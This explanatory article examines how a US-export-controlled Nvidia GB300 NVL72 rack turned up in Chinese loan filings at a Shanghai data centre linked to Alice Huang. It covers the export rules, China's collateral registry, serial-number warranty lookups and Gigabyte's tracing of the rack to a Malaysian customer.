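# The Nvidia Blackwell rack found in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang

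## The rack, the export ban and how the story came out

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg News reported that, according to Chinese loan filings, a GB300 NVL72 was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to the businesswoman Alice Huang. The GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized Nvidia computer that nobody may ship to China without a US licence. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the machine, said it had traced the serial number to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said it did not know how the machine had got to Shanghai.

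The data centre is the Yangtze River Delta Project, a complex in Shanghai's Songjiang district. Restricted Nvidia chips had turned up in China before. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) cites an April 2024 Reuters investigation into Chinese entities that had obtained such chips through local resellers, although Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought them before Washington tightened its controls in November 2023. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's story, the filings were the first sign that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reached a Chinese data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, the company she founded.

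### Chips, servers and racks

The chips are graphics processors, which Nvidia first designed to draw images. They suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. A server is a computer in a data centre that does work for users elsewhere. An AI server of the older kind usually holds eight graphics processors, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes one Shanghai leasing deal that covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips. A rack is the tall metal cabinet that holds the servers.

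Nvidia designs the chips, but other companies, including Gigabyte, Super Micro and Dell, build most of the finished servers. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) explains that these servers often pass through middlemen and distributors before they reach the company that will run them. An investigator who identifies the first buyer may therefore still not know who ended up with the servers.

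In the name GB300 NVL72, G stands for Grace, an ordinary processor that manages the work of the graphics chips, and B stands for Blackwell. NVL72 refers to NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, and the 72 Blackwell Ultra graphics chips it joins. The rack also contains 36 Grace processors. It is about 2 m tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. The whole rack works as a single computer, which is why some news reports describe the Shanghai find as a rack and others as a server or a system. An eight-chip server, by contrast, is a complete computer that can be removed from its rack and shipped alone in a crate.

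The Business Times recalls that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed these machines were too big to smuggle. They are too heavy to carry in luggage, but a freight company could move one, and Gigabyte had already shipped this one abroad once in the ordinary course of business.

The GB200 is the earlier member of the same family and uses the original Blackwell chip instead of Blackwell Ultra. It also comes as a 72-chip rack, though "a GB200 server" can mean something smaller. The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and normally come in eight-chip servers. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Developers worldwide trained their leading AI models on these two chips until Nvidia released better ones.

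### The export rule

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most powerful chips out of China, mainly by requiring an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given destination or buyer. Blackwell chips have always needed one for China. The requirement is not formally a ban, since a seller can always apply, but in practice it comes close. The Straits Times states that the United States does not authorise Blackwell chips for export to China, and President Donald Trump has said he does not want them to go there, at least for now. Re-exporting a controlled machine, which means sending it from one foreign country to another, can also require a US licence.

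The rule for Hopper chips is different. In December 2025 Trump decided, at Jensen Huang's urging, to allow sales of the H200 to China. Oddly, the H100, a closely related but worse chip, stayed off limits.

The date of arrival therefore matters for the H200. A server with H200 chips that reached Shanghai in 2024 arrived while the restriction was in force, but one that arrived in the summer of 2026 may be lawful, and the serial number alone is not enough to tell which it was. Unlicensed shipments of Blackwell hardware to China have never been allowed, so one GB300 rack in Shanghai is better evidence of diversion (the movement of controlled hardware to a place or user that its authorisation does not cover) than a much larger number of H200 servers would be.

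### Importing a chip and renting one

A Chinese company can rent time on Blackwell chips in another country and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. US rules left this practice largely unrestricted for years.

Tencent, the Chinese technology group, is a reported example. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* relays a Barron's report that Tencent was a client of Datasection, a Japanese company with a deal to buy Blackwell chips for data centres in Japan and Australia. The report relied on one unnamed person, and Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny it. Nvidia's spokesperson defended the general practice, saying the rules are designed to let approved firms build and run clouds outside the countries subject to export controls.

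More detail is available on a case from late 2025, in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 GB200 racks, or roughly $3 million each, after securing the Shanghai start-up INF Tech as a client. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips, which matches the figure of 2,300 in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia…*. Export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules of the time. PC Gamer wrongly says the servers arrived in China. The racks went into a data centre in Indonesia, and INF Tech was to use them remotely.

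A new US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

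According to the loan filings, the Shanghai rack was physically in China, so the argument that excused INF Tech's arrangement, that no chip had crossed the Chinese border, does not apply.

### The companies and the people

Alice Huang is a Chinese businesswoman who founded Megaspeed in 2023. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that buys computing hardware and rents it out, and it grew into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Gigabyte, a server assembler, built the GB300 rack. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack to a bank as security for a loan. It describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shanghai Kezhan, whose parent company is in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it raised its own loan in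 late 2025.

Seventy-two chips are a tiny fraction of what Nvidia sells in a year, and the find drew so much attention largely because the data centre was linked to Alice Huang. She and Jensen Huang are not related, but they had a relationship, and he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after revelations that included it. He returned 11 days later, following an intervention by Trump. The Straits Times reports that US intelligence officials had determined that Alice Huang passed information to China's Ministry of State Security. Reporters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang has told Congress that he never gave her secrets. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that she left the company in August 2025. Since all this was already in the news, finding a banned Nvidia machine at a site linked to her raised the question for Congress of how closely Nvidia had watched where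 its products went.

### How the story came out

The reports came within a few weeks of one another:

- By 13 November, Bloomberg had published an earlier investigation into Chinese companies with smuggled Nvidia chips and ties to Alice Huang, which Moon (2026), in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, summarised for the technology site Engadget.
- On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members can receive US-controlled items only under licence.
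- On 25 November Reuters reported that companies with ties to Alice Huang had raised financing against AI servers and modules worth up to $270 million, many of them at the Yangtze River Delta Project. Reuters was careful to add that the records did not establish that any of the servers contained prohibited chips.
- On 27 November Bloomberg supplied what Reuters had lacked, an identification of particular Blackwell machines at the site.
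- On 30 November Gigabyte held a press conference near Taipei and gave its account of the Malaysian sale. Its shares fell nearly 6 per cent that morning while the Taiwanese market rose. On the same day Nvidia announced plans to hire a chief compliance officer and to make overseas buyers use software that tracks the location of its chips.
- On 1 December members of the House of Representatives interviewed Jensen Huang behind closed doors. In his opening statement he said that Nvidia had obeyed the export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China.
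- On 1 December in the United States, and 2 December in Asia, The New York Times reported that nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, 28 of them with Blackwell processors, had gone to companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia with connections to Alice Huang and her family.
- On 3 December a Senate hearing followed.

Most other articles about the Blackwell rack repeat Bloomberg's story, so they don't confirm it independently. The Business Times and Free Malaysia Today reprinted it. Stan retold it for The Next Web and credited Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins and Kari Soo Lindberg, the three reporters who found the documents. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026), which Tom's Hardware published a day after Bloomberg's story, also relies on it. The plural "racks" in the headline is a small error, because Bloomberg identified one rack by its serial number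 and one GB200 server by its description. Articles on other parts of the story are also reprints and add no separate confirmation. Those in AsiaOne and The Korea Times are from Reuters, and the one in The Straits Times is from The New York Times.

That leaves Gigabyte and three newsrooms that investigated for themselves. The newsrooms are less independent of one another than they look. All three worked from Chinese financing records, and Bloomberg and The New York Times both identified machines by checking serial numbers against manufacturers' online records. If a borrower had put false information into its filing, each of them could have repeated it in good faith. Gigabyte could check the serial number against its own record of what it had shipped and to whom, so its statement adds more to Bloomberg's finding than reprints do. Reports differ slightly on how firm that statement was. Reuters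 wrote that Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to the Malaysian shipments, while the Agence France-Presse story in Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), described the company as still investigating whether the Shanghai rack and the Malaysian one were the same machine.

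## How the equipment appeared in Chinese loan filings

All three newsrooms searched records in a public register that protects lenders by letting them check whether another lender already has a claim on a borrower's equipment. A company that borrows against a machine normally keeps and uses it, so a second bank visiting the data centre could not see that the first bank already had a claim on it.

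### The collateral registry

Reuters reporters reviewed dozens of filings in a credit registry at the Chinese central bank, which covers equipment that companies have used to secure loans and other financing, according to The Korea Times. Bloomberg described its documents less specifically, as submissions to Chinese regulators. They were probably entries in the same registry, since they came from the lender and concerned collateral.

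The registry took its present form on 1 January 2021, when China's Civil Code came into force and the State Council, the country's cabinet, brought most registrations of security over movable property into one national online system. The Credit Reference Center of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs it. Lenders don't have to register, but doing so protects their claims. Under Article 403 of the Code, a lender's claim on equipment exists as soon as the contract takes effect, but an unregistered claim does not hold against an outsider who acted in good faith, such as another bank that knew nothing of the loan. Under Article 414, when two lenders have registered claims on the same machine, the one that registered first collects first. Article 745 applies the good-faith rule to leased equipment.

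The lender, or someone acting for it, submits the filing, which contains the names of both parties, a description of the property and the length of the registration. The central bank's rules, in force since February 2022, allow a general description as long as a reader could reasonably tell which property it covers. The lender is responsible for the accuracy of the entry. The Credit Reference Center does not check the contents, and nobody from the central bank inspects the machine.

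Anyone who opens an account can search the registry, but only by the borrower's name, not by an equipment model such as "GB300". The reporters therefore needed company names first, and they concentrated on companies with ties to Alice Huang. The results are not evidence that those companies held more restricted hardware than other Chinese firms.

A lender has good reason to include a serial number even where a general description would be enough. A data centre may hold hundreds of identical servers belonging to several companies, and a bank that has registered a claim on "one server" may have trouble proving which one. The number also makes it harder for a borrower to replace a good machine with a broken one, or to offer the same machine to two banks. Chinese lenders have lost money on collateral pledged more than once. In 2014 banks discovered that a trader at the port of Qingdao had borrowed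 several times against the same stocks of metal.

### Pledges and finance leases

In a pledge, as the news reports use the word, a company borrows money against a rack it owns. The bank estimates what the rack would fetch in a quick sale and lends part of that amount. The two sign a loan contract and a security contract, and the bank registers its claim. The company keeps the rack, rents out its computing power and repays the loan from the income. Once the loan is repaid, the bank cancels the registration. If the company stops paying, the bank can force a sale, take the outstanding debt from the proceeds and return anything left over. If the sale doesn't cover the debt, the company still owes the difference.

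Under Chinese law, a claim on equipment is a "pledge" only if the borrower hands the equipment over. If the borrower keeps it, the claim is a mortgage. Shuoyao's deal was almost certainly a mortgage, because a bank would have no reason to take possession of a 1,500 kg computer that needs liquid cooling.

In a finance lease, the lender owns the machine. In the simplest version, the company chooses a server, the leasing firm buys it from the supplier, and the company pays rent for several years. The rent covers the price plus interest, and at the end the company usually takes ownership for a token sum. A company that already has the server can use a sale and leaseback, in which it sells the server to the leasing firm for cash and immediately rents it back. The server never moves, and the arrangement is effectively a loan, except that the leasing firm now holds the title.

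Companies in China commonly pay for AI computing this way. 东方财富网's *粤港湾智算获近12亿融资加持 资金定向用于算力基础设施扩容* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from July, describes a Shenzhen company's finance lease of about 1.185 billion yuan with SPDB Financial Leasing to fund an expansion of its computing capacity. Shuoyao's and Kezhan's deals were less than a tenth of that size.

### The filings

Bloomberg's report covered two borrowers at the Yangtze River Delta Project, Shanghai Shuoyao and Shanghai Kezhan. A third, Shanghai Longjie, appears in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's story published by Paktechstan, a Pakistani technology site. The details of the Longjie loan are weaker evidence because they are second-hand, and they need checking against Bloomberg's text before anyone relies on them. Faisal also overstates the main finding, calling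 it the first hard evidence that Nvidia's most powerful chips had reached China at all, whereas Bloomberg's claim was about a data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed.

| Borrower | Lender | Date | Sum | Equipment | Form of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | Shanghai Innovation Bank | Documents of November 2026 | 96 million yuan ($14 million) | One GB300 NVL72 rack; other items unknown | Serial number |
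| Shanghai Kezhan | Finance-leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency | Late 2025 | 90 million yuan (about $13 million) | A GB200 server and 32 H200 servers | Description; no serial number reported |
| Shanghai Longjie (from Faisal) | Shanghai Innovation Bank | Not reported | 200 million yuan (about $29 million) | Hopper servers built by Super Micro and Dell; number not reported | Manufacturer and chip generation |

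The date in Shuoyao's row is the date of the documents. The loan may be older, because a lender can register its claim some time after signing the contract. The date also doesn't show when the rack arrived. Gigabyte says the shipment to Malaysia took place in late 2025, so if this is the same machine, it could have taken most of a year to reach Shanghai.

Kezhan's "GB200 server" could be a full rack or a single tray from a rack, and outsiders have no serial number to look up.

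The Business Times describes Kezhan's deal as a loan from a finance-leasing firm. That sounds like a sale and leaseback, although no source specifies the structure. If the GB200 server was part of the leased property, its legal owner was a company wholly owned by an arm of the Shanghai government.

Kezhan's financing is much easier to explain than Shuoyao's loan, because the 32 H200 servers could plausibly have supported all of it, with the GB200 server as a small extra. In the Reuters records, a different Shanghai company, Century Litong, leased up to 512 servers in 2024 with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about 2.8 million yuan each. At that value, 32 servers would be worth about 89 million yuan, close to the 90 million Kezhan raised. The match may be a coincidence, since Reuters could not establish which chips Century Litong's servers contained and the deals were a year apart.

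### Could one rack secure $14 million?

At legal prices, one rack could not have been worth as much as the loan it secured. Indosat paid roughly $3.1 million each for its GB200 racks in late 2025, and Shuoyao's loan was four and a half times that. A GB300 rack costs more than a GB200, but even at $4 million, the loan would have been three and a half times the rack's price.

No source gives a Chinese price for a GB300 NVL72, so the nearest guide is the B300 server, which has eight Blackwell Ultra chips. According to *倒卖B300*, an article in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) on the Shenzhen resale trade, the server's US factory price is about $550,000. Traders told the magazine that one in stock in Shenzhen cost 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026 and more than 15 million in September. By 10 October the asking price had passed 17 million yuan, about $2.5 million. In late November, Ferreira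 (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American level, in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

The headline of *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". This almost certainly refers to an eight-chip server, because the figure falls between the October and late November prices for one. If it were the price of a 72-chip rack, smuggled racks would have been cheaper in Shenzhen than legal ones were in Indonesia.

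A GB300 NVL72 has as many Blackwell Ultra chips as nine B300 servers, so multiplying the server prices by nine gives a rough value for the rack. The conversion uses the rate implied by Bloomberg's figures, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

| Price of one B300 server | Nine servers | Shuoyao's loan as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| US factory price, $550,000 | $5.0 million | 283% |
| Shenzhen, April 2026, 5.5 to 7 million yuan | $7.2 to 9.2 million | 152% to 194% |
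| Shenzhen, September 2026, 15 million yuan | $19.7 million | 71% |
| Shenzhen, 10 October 2026, 17 million yuan | $22.3 million | 63% |
| China, late November 2026, $3.4 million | $30.6 million | 46% |

One rack could have covered the loan only if the bank accepted the grey-market price, and only after that price rose sharply during 2026. A loan agreed in April would have been far too large for one rack to cover.

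Multiplying the server price by nine probably overstates the rack's value. At the American price, nine servers cost $5 million, well above what Indosat paid for a GB200 rack with the same number of chips. A rack is also harder to resell. A small company can plug in one eight-chip server, while a GB300 NVL72 needs a strong floor, a lot of power and a liquid-cooling system. The Shenzhen figures are also asking prices, and many people in that market have nothing to sell. 财经杂志 followed one would-be middleman who spent two months looking for B300 servers without completing a deal. One seller had a single server in stock and would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for later delivery.

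Even large international banks find chips hard to value as collateral. 金融界's *银行进入亚洲GPU融资领域，已在约38亿美元贷款中发挥关键作用* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on chip-backed lending in Asia, describes American banks calling in specialists from head office to value them. Those loans were for chips in places such as Indonesia and Thailand. A bank lending against a smuggled rack would also have to consider who would repair it and whether its price would collapse if Washington relaxed its export rules.

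More likely, the rack was only part of the security. Bloomberg reported that the gear at the site "included" the rack and that Shuoyao offered "the hardware" as collateral, so the collateral may have included other machines. No source gives a full list of what Shuoyao pledged. It might also have assigned its rental income from customers to the bank, or a parent company might have guaranteed the debt. Such guarantees do occur in the business. For example, Lettall Electronic disclosed that it had guaranteed the equipment leases of Century Litong, which it owns. A guarantee is a promise to pay, not a claim on a machine, so it need not appear in the collateral registry.

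The equipment's stated value may also have been too high. *黄乐，和她在国内的千亿算力局* (李丹Fintalk, 2026), a Chinese finance commentary that draws on reporting by the magazine Caixin, alleges that Shuoyao sold software to Kezhan at a high price, and that Kezhan bundled it with servers and sold the package to data-centre parks for even more. It says that local governments and financial institutions supplied most of the money, and that the trades drew the attention of Shanghai authorities, who suspected the companies were trading mainly to generate invoices. The companies reportedly did not give a convincing explanation at the time. The allegation concerns a general pattern of sales, not the GB300 rack, but if it is right, a lender relying on invoices between these companies could have overestimated what the equipment was worth.

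### What a filing can establish

A filing is good evidence that a lender declared a claim on a particular item, relying at least partly on what the borrower told it. The lender has reason to describe the item accurately, because it wants its money back and a false description would weaken its claim in court. Shuoyao's bank had no obvious motive to invent a Blackwell rack.

Bloomberg's warranty search showed that the serial number belongs to a real GB300 rack, so it was not invented at random. Shuoyao could still have copied the number from a rack elsewhere and borrowed against a machine it did not own, which 2026 prices would have made tempting. It seems more likely that Shuoyao had the rack, because copying would have meant obtaining a genuine number and hoping that nobody from the bank asked to see the machine. A careful bank would send someone to read the label on the cabinet, but it is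 not known whether Shanghai Innovation Bank did so.

Even an accurate filing does not show that the rack was running. Bloomberg wrote that the two companies had "installed" the Blackwell equipment, but installed equipment can sit unused for months while its owner waits for power, cooling or a customer. The registry has no record of who used the chips or for what.

China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) summarises the Reuters findings and notes that the declared values describe property covered by a financing deal, not necessarily new spending or separate purchases. A company that refinances a server can register it again with another lender, so adding up the filings may count the same server twice.

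### What the lenders may have known

Faisal points to the lenders' government ties and their willingness to accept restricted hardware. A Shanghai government agency owned Kezhan's leasing firm. Shanghai Innovation Bank, which specialises in lending to technology companies, began as a joint venture between Silicon Valley Bank, the Californian bank that failed in 2023, and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, in which the city government has a large stake. It was called SPD Silicon Valley Bank until 2024.

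A bank with that history would very likely have known that the United States restricts Nvidia's best chips. Its documents included the rack's serial number, so it could have found out exactly what the machine was. The leasing firm had a description that mentioned GB200. It is reasonable to think both lenders knew that Nvidia could not freely sell the hardware in China.

It is less clear whether the lenders knew how the equipment had arrived. A lender would normally ask for an invoice to show that the borrower owned it, and perhaps for customs papers, but no source reports what these two lenders saw. A Chinese invoice from the last middleman would show a purchase without revealing anything about Malaysia. The lenders may also have felt little need to ask, since American export controls are not Chinese law and, as 财经杂志 notes, China's foreign ministry has objected to such technology blockades.

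The bank then entered its claim in a register that the public can search. If it had wanted to keep the rack secret, it could have left the claim unregistered and accepted the legal risk, or used a general description without a serial number. It did neither, which suggests that its staff treated the loan as routine, or at least worried more about rival creditors than about foreign journalists.

None of this is evidence of a decision by the national government. A loan of $14 million is small for a bank, and a credit committee in Shanghai could approve one without anyone in Beijing knowing. State-backed firms also finance a lot of computing equipment. For example, an arm of the aviation and defence group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million for Century Litong, and those may not have contained restricted chips.

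## How a serial number identified the rack

Reporters identified the rack without seeing it, using the serial number that Shuoyao's bank had included in the filing. They entered the number in a public online warranty lookup, which showed what product it belonged to, and from that they could infer which chips were inside.

The method works because manufacturers give every unit its own serial number. Gigabyte's *Product Model & Serial Number*, a help page for customers, explains that a model number identifies a type of product and may reflect its specifications, while a serial number distinguishes one unit from others of the same model. If a filing contains only a serial number, someone must therefore match it to a model to learn anything about the chips.

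### Bloomberg's search

According to Stan, Bloomberg ran the rack's serial number through a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had built it. The Reuters story in AsiaOne says Bloomberg also identified the Blackwell chips from serial numbers in the Chinese documents. If the database gave only the manufacturer, Bloomberg must have taken the model name from the filing, and so relied on the borrower for it. Gigabyte's later statement mostly removes the doubt about the model, because the company checked the number against its own records and, according to Reuters, did not dispute what the machine was.

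The model is enough to identify the chips, because a GB300 NVL72 ships with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and Nvidia makes no version with weaker chips for the Chinese market.

### The New York Times's search

New York Times reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of filings that never mention Nvidia, according to the article in The Straits Times. In the filings, borrowers listed serial numbers for machines they called "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". The reporters compared those numbers with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, and concluded that most of the servers held H100 or H200 chips and that 28 held Blackwell chips.

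"Module" could mean a single chip on its mounting or a board that holds eight. According to the Reuters records in The Korea Times, a company called Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 AI computing modules for a $70 million loan in April 2026, or about $278,000 per module. That is several times the price of one Hopper chip and closer to the price of an eight-chip board or server, so each module was probably a group of chips, unless the loan had other security.

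Eight-chip servers are also harder to identify from a model name than an NVL72 is. Super Micro, for example, has sold the SYS-821GE-TNHR with either H100 or H200 chips, so a reporter whose lookup returned only that name would need a more detailed part number or a record of the configuration to tell which chips it had. The Times's finding that these were Hopper servers is therefore more reliable than any claim about which had H100s and which had H200s. The difference matters legally because the United States now allows H200 sales to China but not H100 sales. The Blackwell finding doesn't have this ambiguity, because Blackwell chips need a different board from Hopper chips and manufacturers sell Blackwell servers under different model names.

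Gigabyte, one of the two manufacturers, asked the Times to share the records and said it was looking into them. Super Micro, the other, denied doing business with the Huang-linked companies. That could be true even if every match is correct, because a middleman could have bought the servers and resold them.

### What a lookup returns

A warranty lookup typically returns only a few details. The *Check Warranty* page of Kioxia, a Japanese maker of storage drives, accepts a list of numbers and has columns for the serial number, part number, warranty status and remarks. The Times worked out the processors from Gigabyte's and Super Micro's records, so those records must include at least a model or part number.

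A serial number lookup evidently does not show the buyer's name, since Bloomberg had to ask Gigabyte whom it had sold the rack to, and Gigabyte declined to answer. A lookup also would not show where a machine is now, because a manufacturer knows where it sent a server but may hear nothing after a resale.

A server's warranty record is not a list of its chips either. Under Gigabyte's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information*, graphics processors from other companies are covered by their own manufacturer's warranty or the terms of the purchase order. A warranty date could still be useful evidence if a lookup provides one. According to the same page, Gigabyte's standard server warranty lasts three years from the invoice date, or from when the equipment goes into service if it needs installation at the customer's premises. A rack like this one would normally need installation, so its warranty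 start date might show when it first went into service. An expiry date in late 2028 or early 2029 would fit Gigabyte's account of a shipment in late 2025.

It also matters which serial number the borrower copied down. Super Micro's guide to finding serial numbers shows separate labels for the system, the chassis (the metal case), the motherboard, the power supply and several smaller parts. A power supply's number would identify only the power supply, not the processors. A reader could also count one server twice if one filing listed its system number and another listed its chassis number.

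### Three grades of identification

The best identifications use a serial number to find the model. The GB300 rack and the Times's servers were both identified this way, although only the rack's identification is supported by a manufacturer's public statement. The borrower supplies the serial number but does not control what the manufacturer's website returns, and anyone with the filing can repeat the search.

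The evidence for Shanghai Kezhan's GB200 server is weaker, because it rests on the borrower's own written description and outsiders have no reported serial number to check. Kezhan could have been mistaken, or a seller could have deceived it. But it had no obvious reason to invent the server, since the deal barely depended on it financially. The description is probably true, but matching the evidence for the GB300 rack would require a photograph of the label or the leasing firm's copy of the invoice.

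Identifying chips from declared specifications is even less reliable, because a figure such as total computing power also comes from the borrower and may match several products. Some of the Reuters records allow only this kind of identification, and one is detailed enough to show how much it can establish.

### Working back from 989 petaFLOPS

One deal in the Reuters records covered 128 servers at the Yangtze River Delta Project. Each server had eight graphics processors, making 1,024 chips in total. The records list their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and a teraFLOPS is a trillion. Dividing 989 petaFLOPS by 1,024 chips gives about 966 teraFLOPS per chip.

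Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS for the version of the H100 made for eight-chip servers, using 16-bit arithmetic, the format developers commonly use to train AI models. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 989 teraFLOPS. The data sheet also lists 989 teraFLOPS as the peak with sparsity for another format, TF32.

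The table shows the 16-bit peak without sparsity, multiplied by 1,024, for each of the main candidates. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules of the time.

| Chip | Peak per chip, teraFLOPS | 1,024 chips, petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 152 |
| A100 or A800 | 312 | 319 |
| H100 on a plug-in card | 756 | 774 |
| H100, H200 or H800 in an eight-chip server | 989 | 1,013 |
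| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 2,304 |
| Figure in the Reuters records | 966 | 989 |

Only the Hopper chips come close, and their total is still 24 petaFLOPS too high. The mismatch is probably an arithmetic slip. Computer memory often comes in multiples of 1,024, and if whoever prepared the document converted teraFLOPS to petaFLOPS by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000, the result would be exactly 989. Rounding the cluster down to a thousand chips would give the same figure, as would copying the figure for one chip with the wrong unit. Each of these mistakes starts from a chip rated at 989 teraFLOPS, so the mismatch only slightly weakens the inference.

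Chinese chips are a poorer match. Published estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at roughly 800 teraFLOPS, so 1,024 of them would be nearly a fifth too slow. A separate inventory for the same data centre listed more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards. Builders of Hopper clusters often install one of these cards per graphics processor, which makes it more likely that the processors were Nvidia's too.

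The calculation from the filing's figure can't distinguish between the H100, H200 and H800, because all three have the same peak 16-bit performance. The H200 differs from the H100 in its memory. The H800 has slower connections between chips and much less capacity for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations.

The legal position depends on which chip the servers contain. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The H100 has needed a licence throughout, and the H200 needed one when it came out in 2024. The 128 servers appear to belong to a group of leases that Century Litong signed between May and December 2024. They could be H800 machines imported lawfully in 2023 and financed a year later, or smuggled H100s, so Reuters was right to be cautious about the records.

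### How the method can go wrong

A lookup of a mistyped serial number usually finds no product. Intel's help page *Error Message* explains that the company's warranty tool reports that it could not locate the product when the serial number and part number do not match. A random typo is very unlikely to make an ordinary server's serial number come up as a GB300 NVL72.

A typing error in the last digit or two is a bigger problem. Manufacturers often number units in sequence, so the wrong number could belong to the next rack off the same production line. The lookup would then return the right model, and the conclusion that Shuoyao had a GB300 rack would still hold, but the shipping record would belong to a different rack, possibly with a different buyer. A typing error is therefore more likely to undermine the Malaysian part of the story than the identification of the chips. A clear photograph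 of the label would reveal the error.

A serial number copied from another rack passes every online check because the number is genuine. The copying would be discovered if the real rack turned up elsewhere with the same number, or if a bank inspector went to Shanghai and found no rack.

The contents of a machine can also change while its serial number stays the same. Intel's *Where to Find the Product Code and Serial Number* tells owners of its data-centre systems who replace a main board to write the old system's identity onto the new one, so that customer support still recognises the machine. It also gives the command for writing the serial number. A serial number read electronically can therefore be edited, and a match identifies what left the factory, which may not be what is in the cabinet today.

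The obvious way to alter an eight-chip server is to remove the board that carries the graphics processors and sell or replace it. A GB300 NVL72 holds its chips in 18 removable trays of four, so an owner could sell some trays and still have a cabinet with a valid rack serial number. The rack's serial number is good evidence that Shuoyao had a GB300 NVL72, but not that all 72 chips were still inside.

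A manufacturer might notice such changes if the machine came back for repair. Supermicro inspects all returns and refuses systems to which customers have added parts. But its warranty covers only the original purchaser, so the owner of a smuggled server would have little reason to send it back. An inspector in the data centre could compare the serial numbers on the trays or boards with the factory's record of the parts it installed.

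A lender's claim filing records where the parties said a machine was on a particular date, and the machine may have moved since. This matters more for the servers in the 2024 leases than for the GB300 rack, whose documents were only weeks old when Bloomberg published. The rack's weight and need for liquid cooling also make a quick move less likely. A visit or a newer filing with a different address would reveal a move.

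Serial numbers are most useful when a borrower has pledged the same machine twice. If both filings include the number, a reporter can compare them and find the duplicate. When the filings each say only "128 AI servers", the reporter can't tell whether they cover the same 128 machines or 256 different ones. The registry's search page doesn't help much because it searches by borrower, and the duplicate may be under another company's name.

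### Gigabyte's check of its shipment records

Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to its own shipments to a customer in Malaysia. The company's internal records link a serial number to an order, a buyer and a date, as well as to the product that a public lookup identifies.

The test makes it much less likely that someone at Shuoyao made the number up or that the match was a fault in the warranty website. The shipment date also makes sense, because manufacturers began delivering GB300 racks only in the second half of 2025.

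Gigabyte's acknowledgement of the shipment also deserves more weight than a denial would have, because it hurt the company. Gigabyte's shares were falling, and it could have ended much of its trouble by saying that the serial number was false or belonged to an ordinary server. It offered no innocent explanation for the equipment's presence in China.

Reuters referred to "serial numbers" and "AI servers", while Bloomberg identified one rack by its serial number. The difference may just be loose wording, or the filing or Gigabyte's records may have given numbers for the trays as well as the cabinet. Matching tray numbers would be stronger evidence than the rack number alone, because someone copying a label from the outside of a cabinet would not normally have them.

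Gigabyte's check started from the number in the Chinese filing, so it would have found the same shipment if Shuoyao had copied that number from a rack in Malaysia. Gigabyte's records show that the rack existed and where the company sent it, but the evidence that it reached Shanghai comes from the filing. The Malaysian customer could resolve the doubt by showing the rack to an inspector. If it is still there with its original label and trays, the number in Shanghai is a copy. If the customer can't produce it, the filing becomes much harder to dismiss.

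## How the rack was traced to a sale in Malaysia

Before Bloomberg published, it gave Gigabyte the rack's serial number and asked who had first bought the machine and when, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達GB300遭爆流入中國！彭博點名技嘉 公司深夜發重訊澄清出貨流向*, a Taiwanese news report. Gigabyte did not disclose the Malaysian shipment. It declined to answer, citing company policy, and said only that its business followed the applicable rules. The article also reports that the model behind the serial number matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72, so Bloomberg did not have to rely on the borrower's description of the machine.

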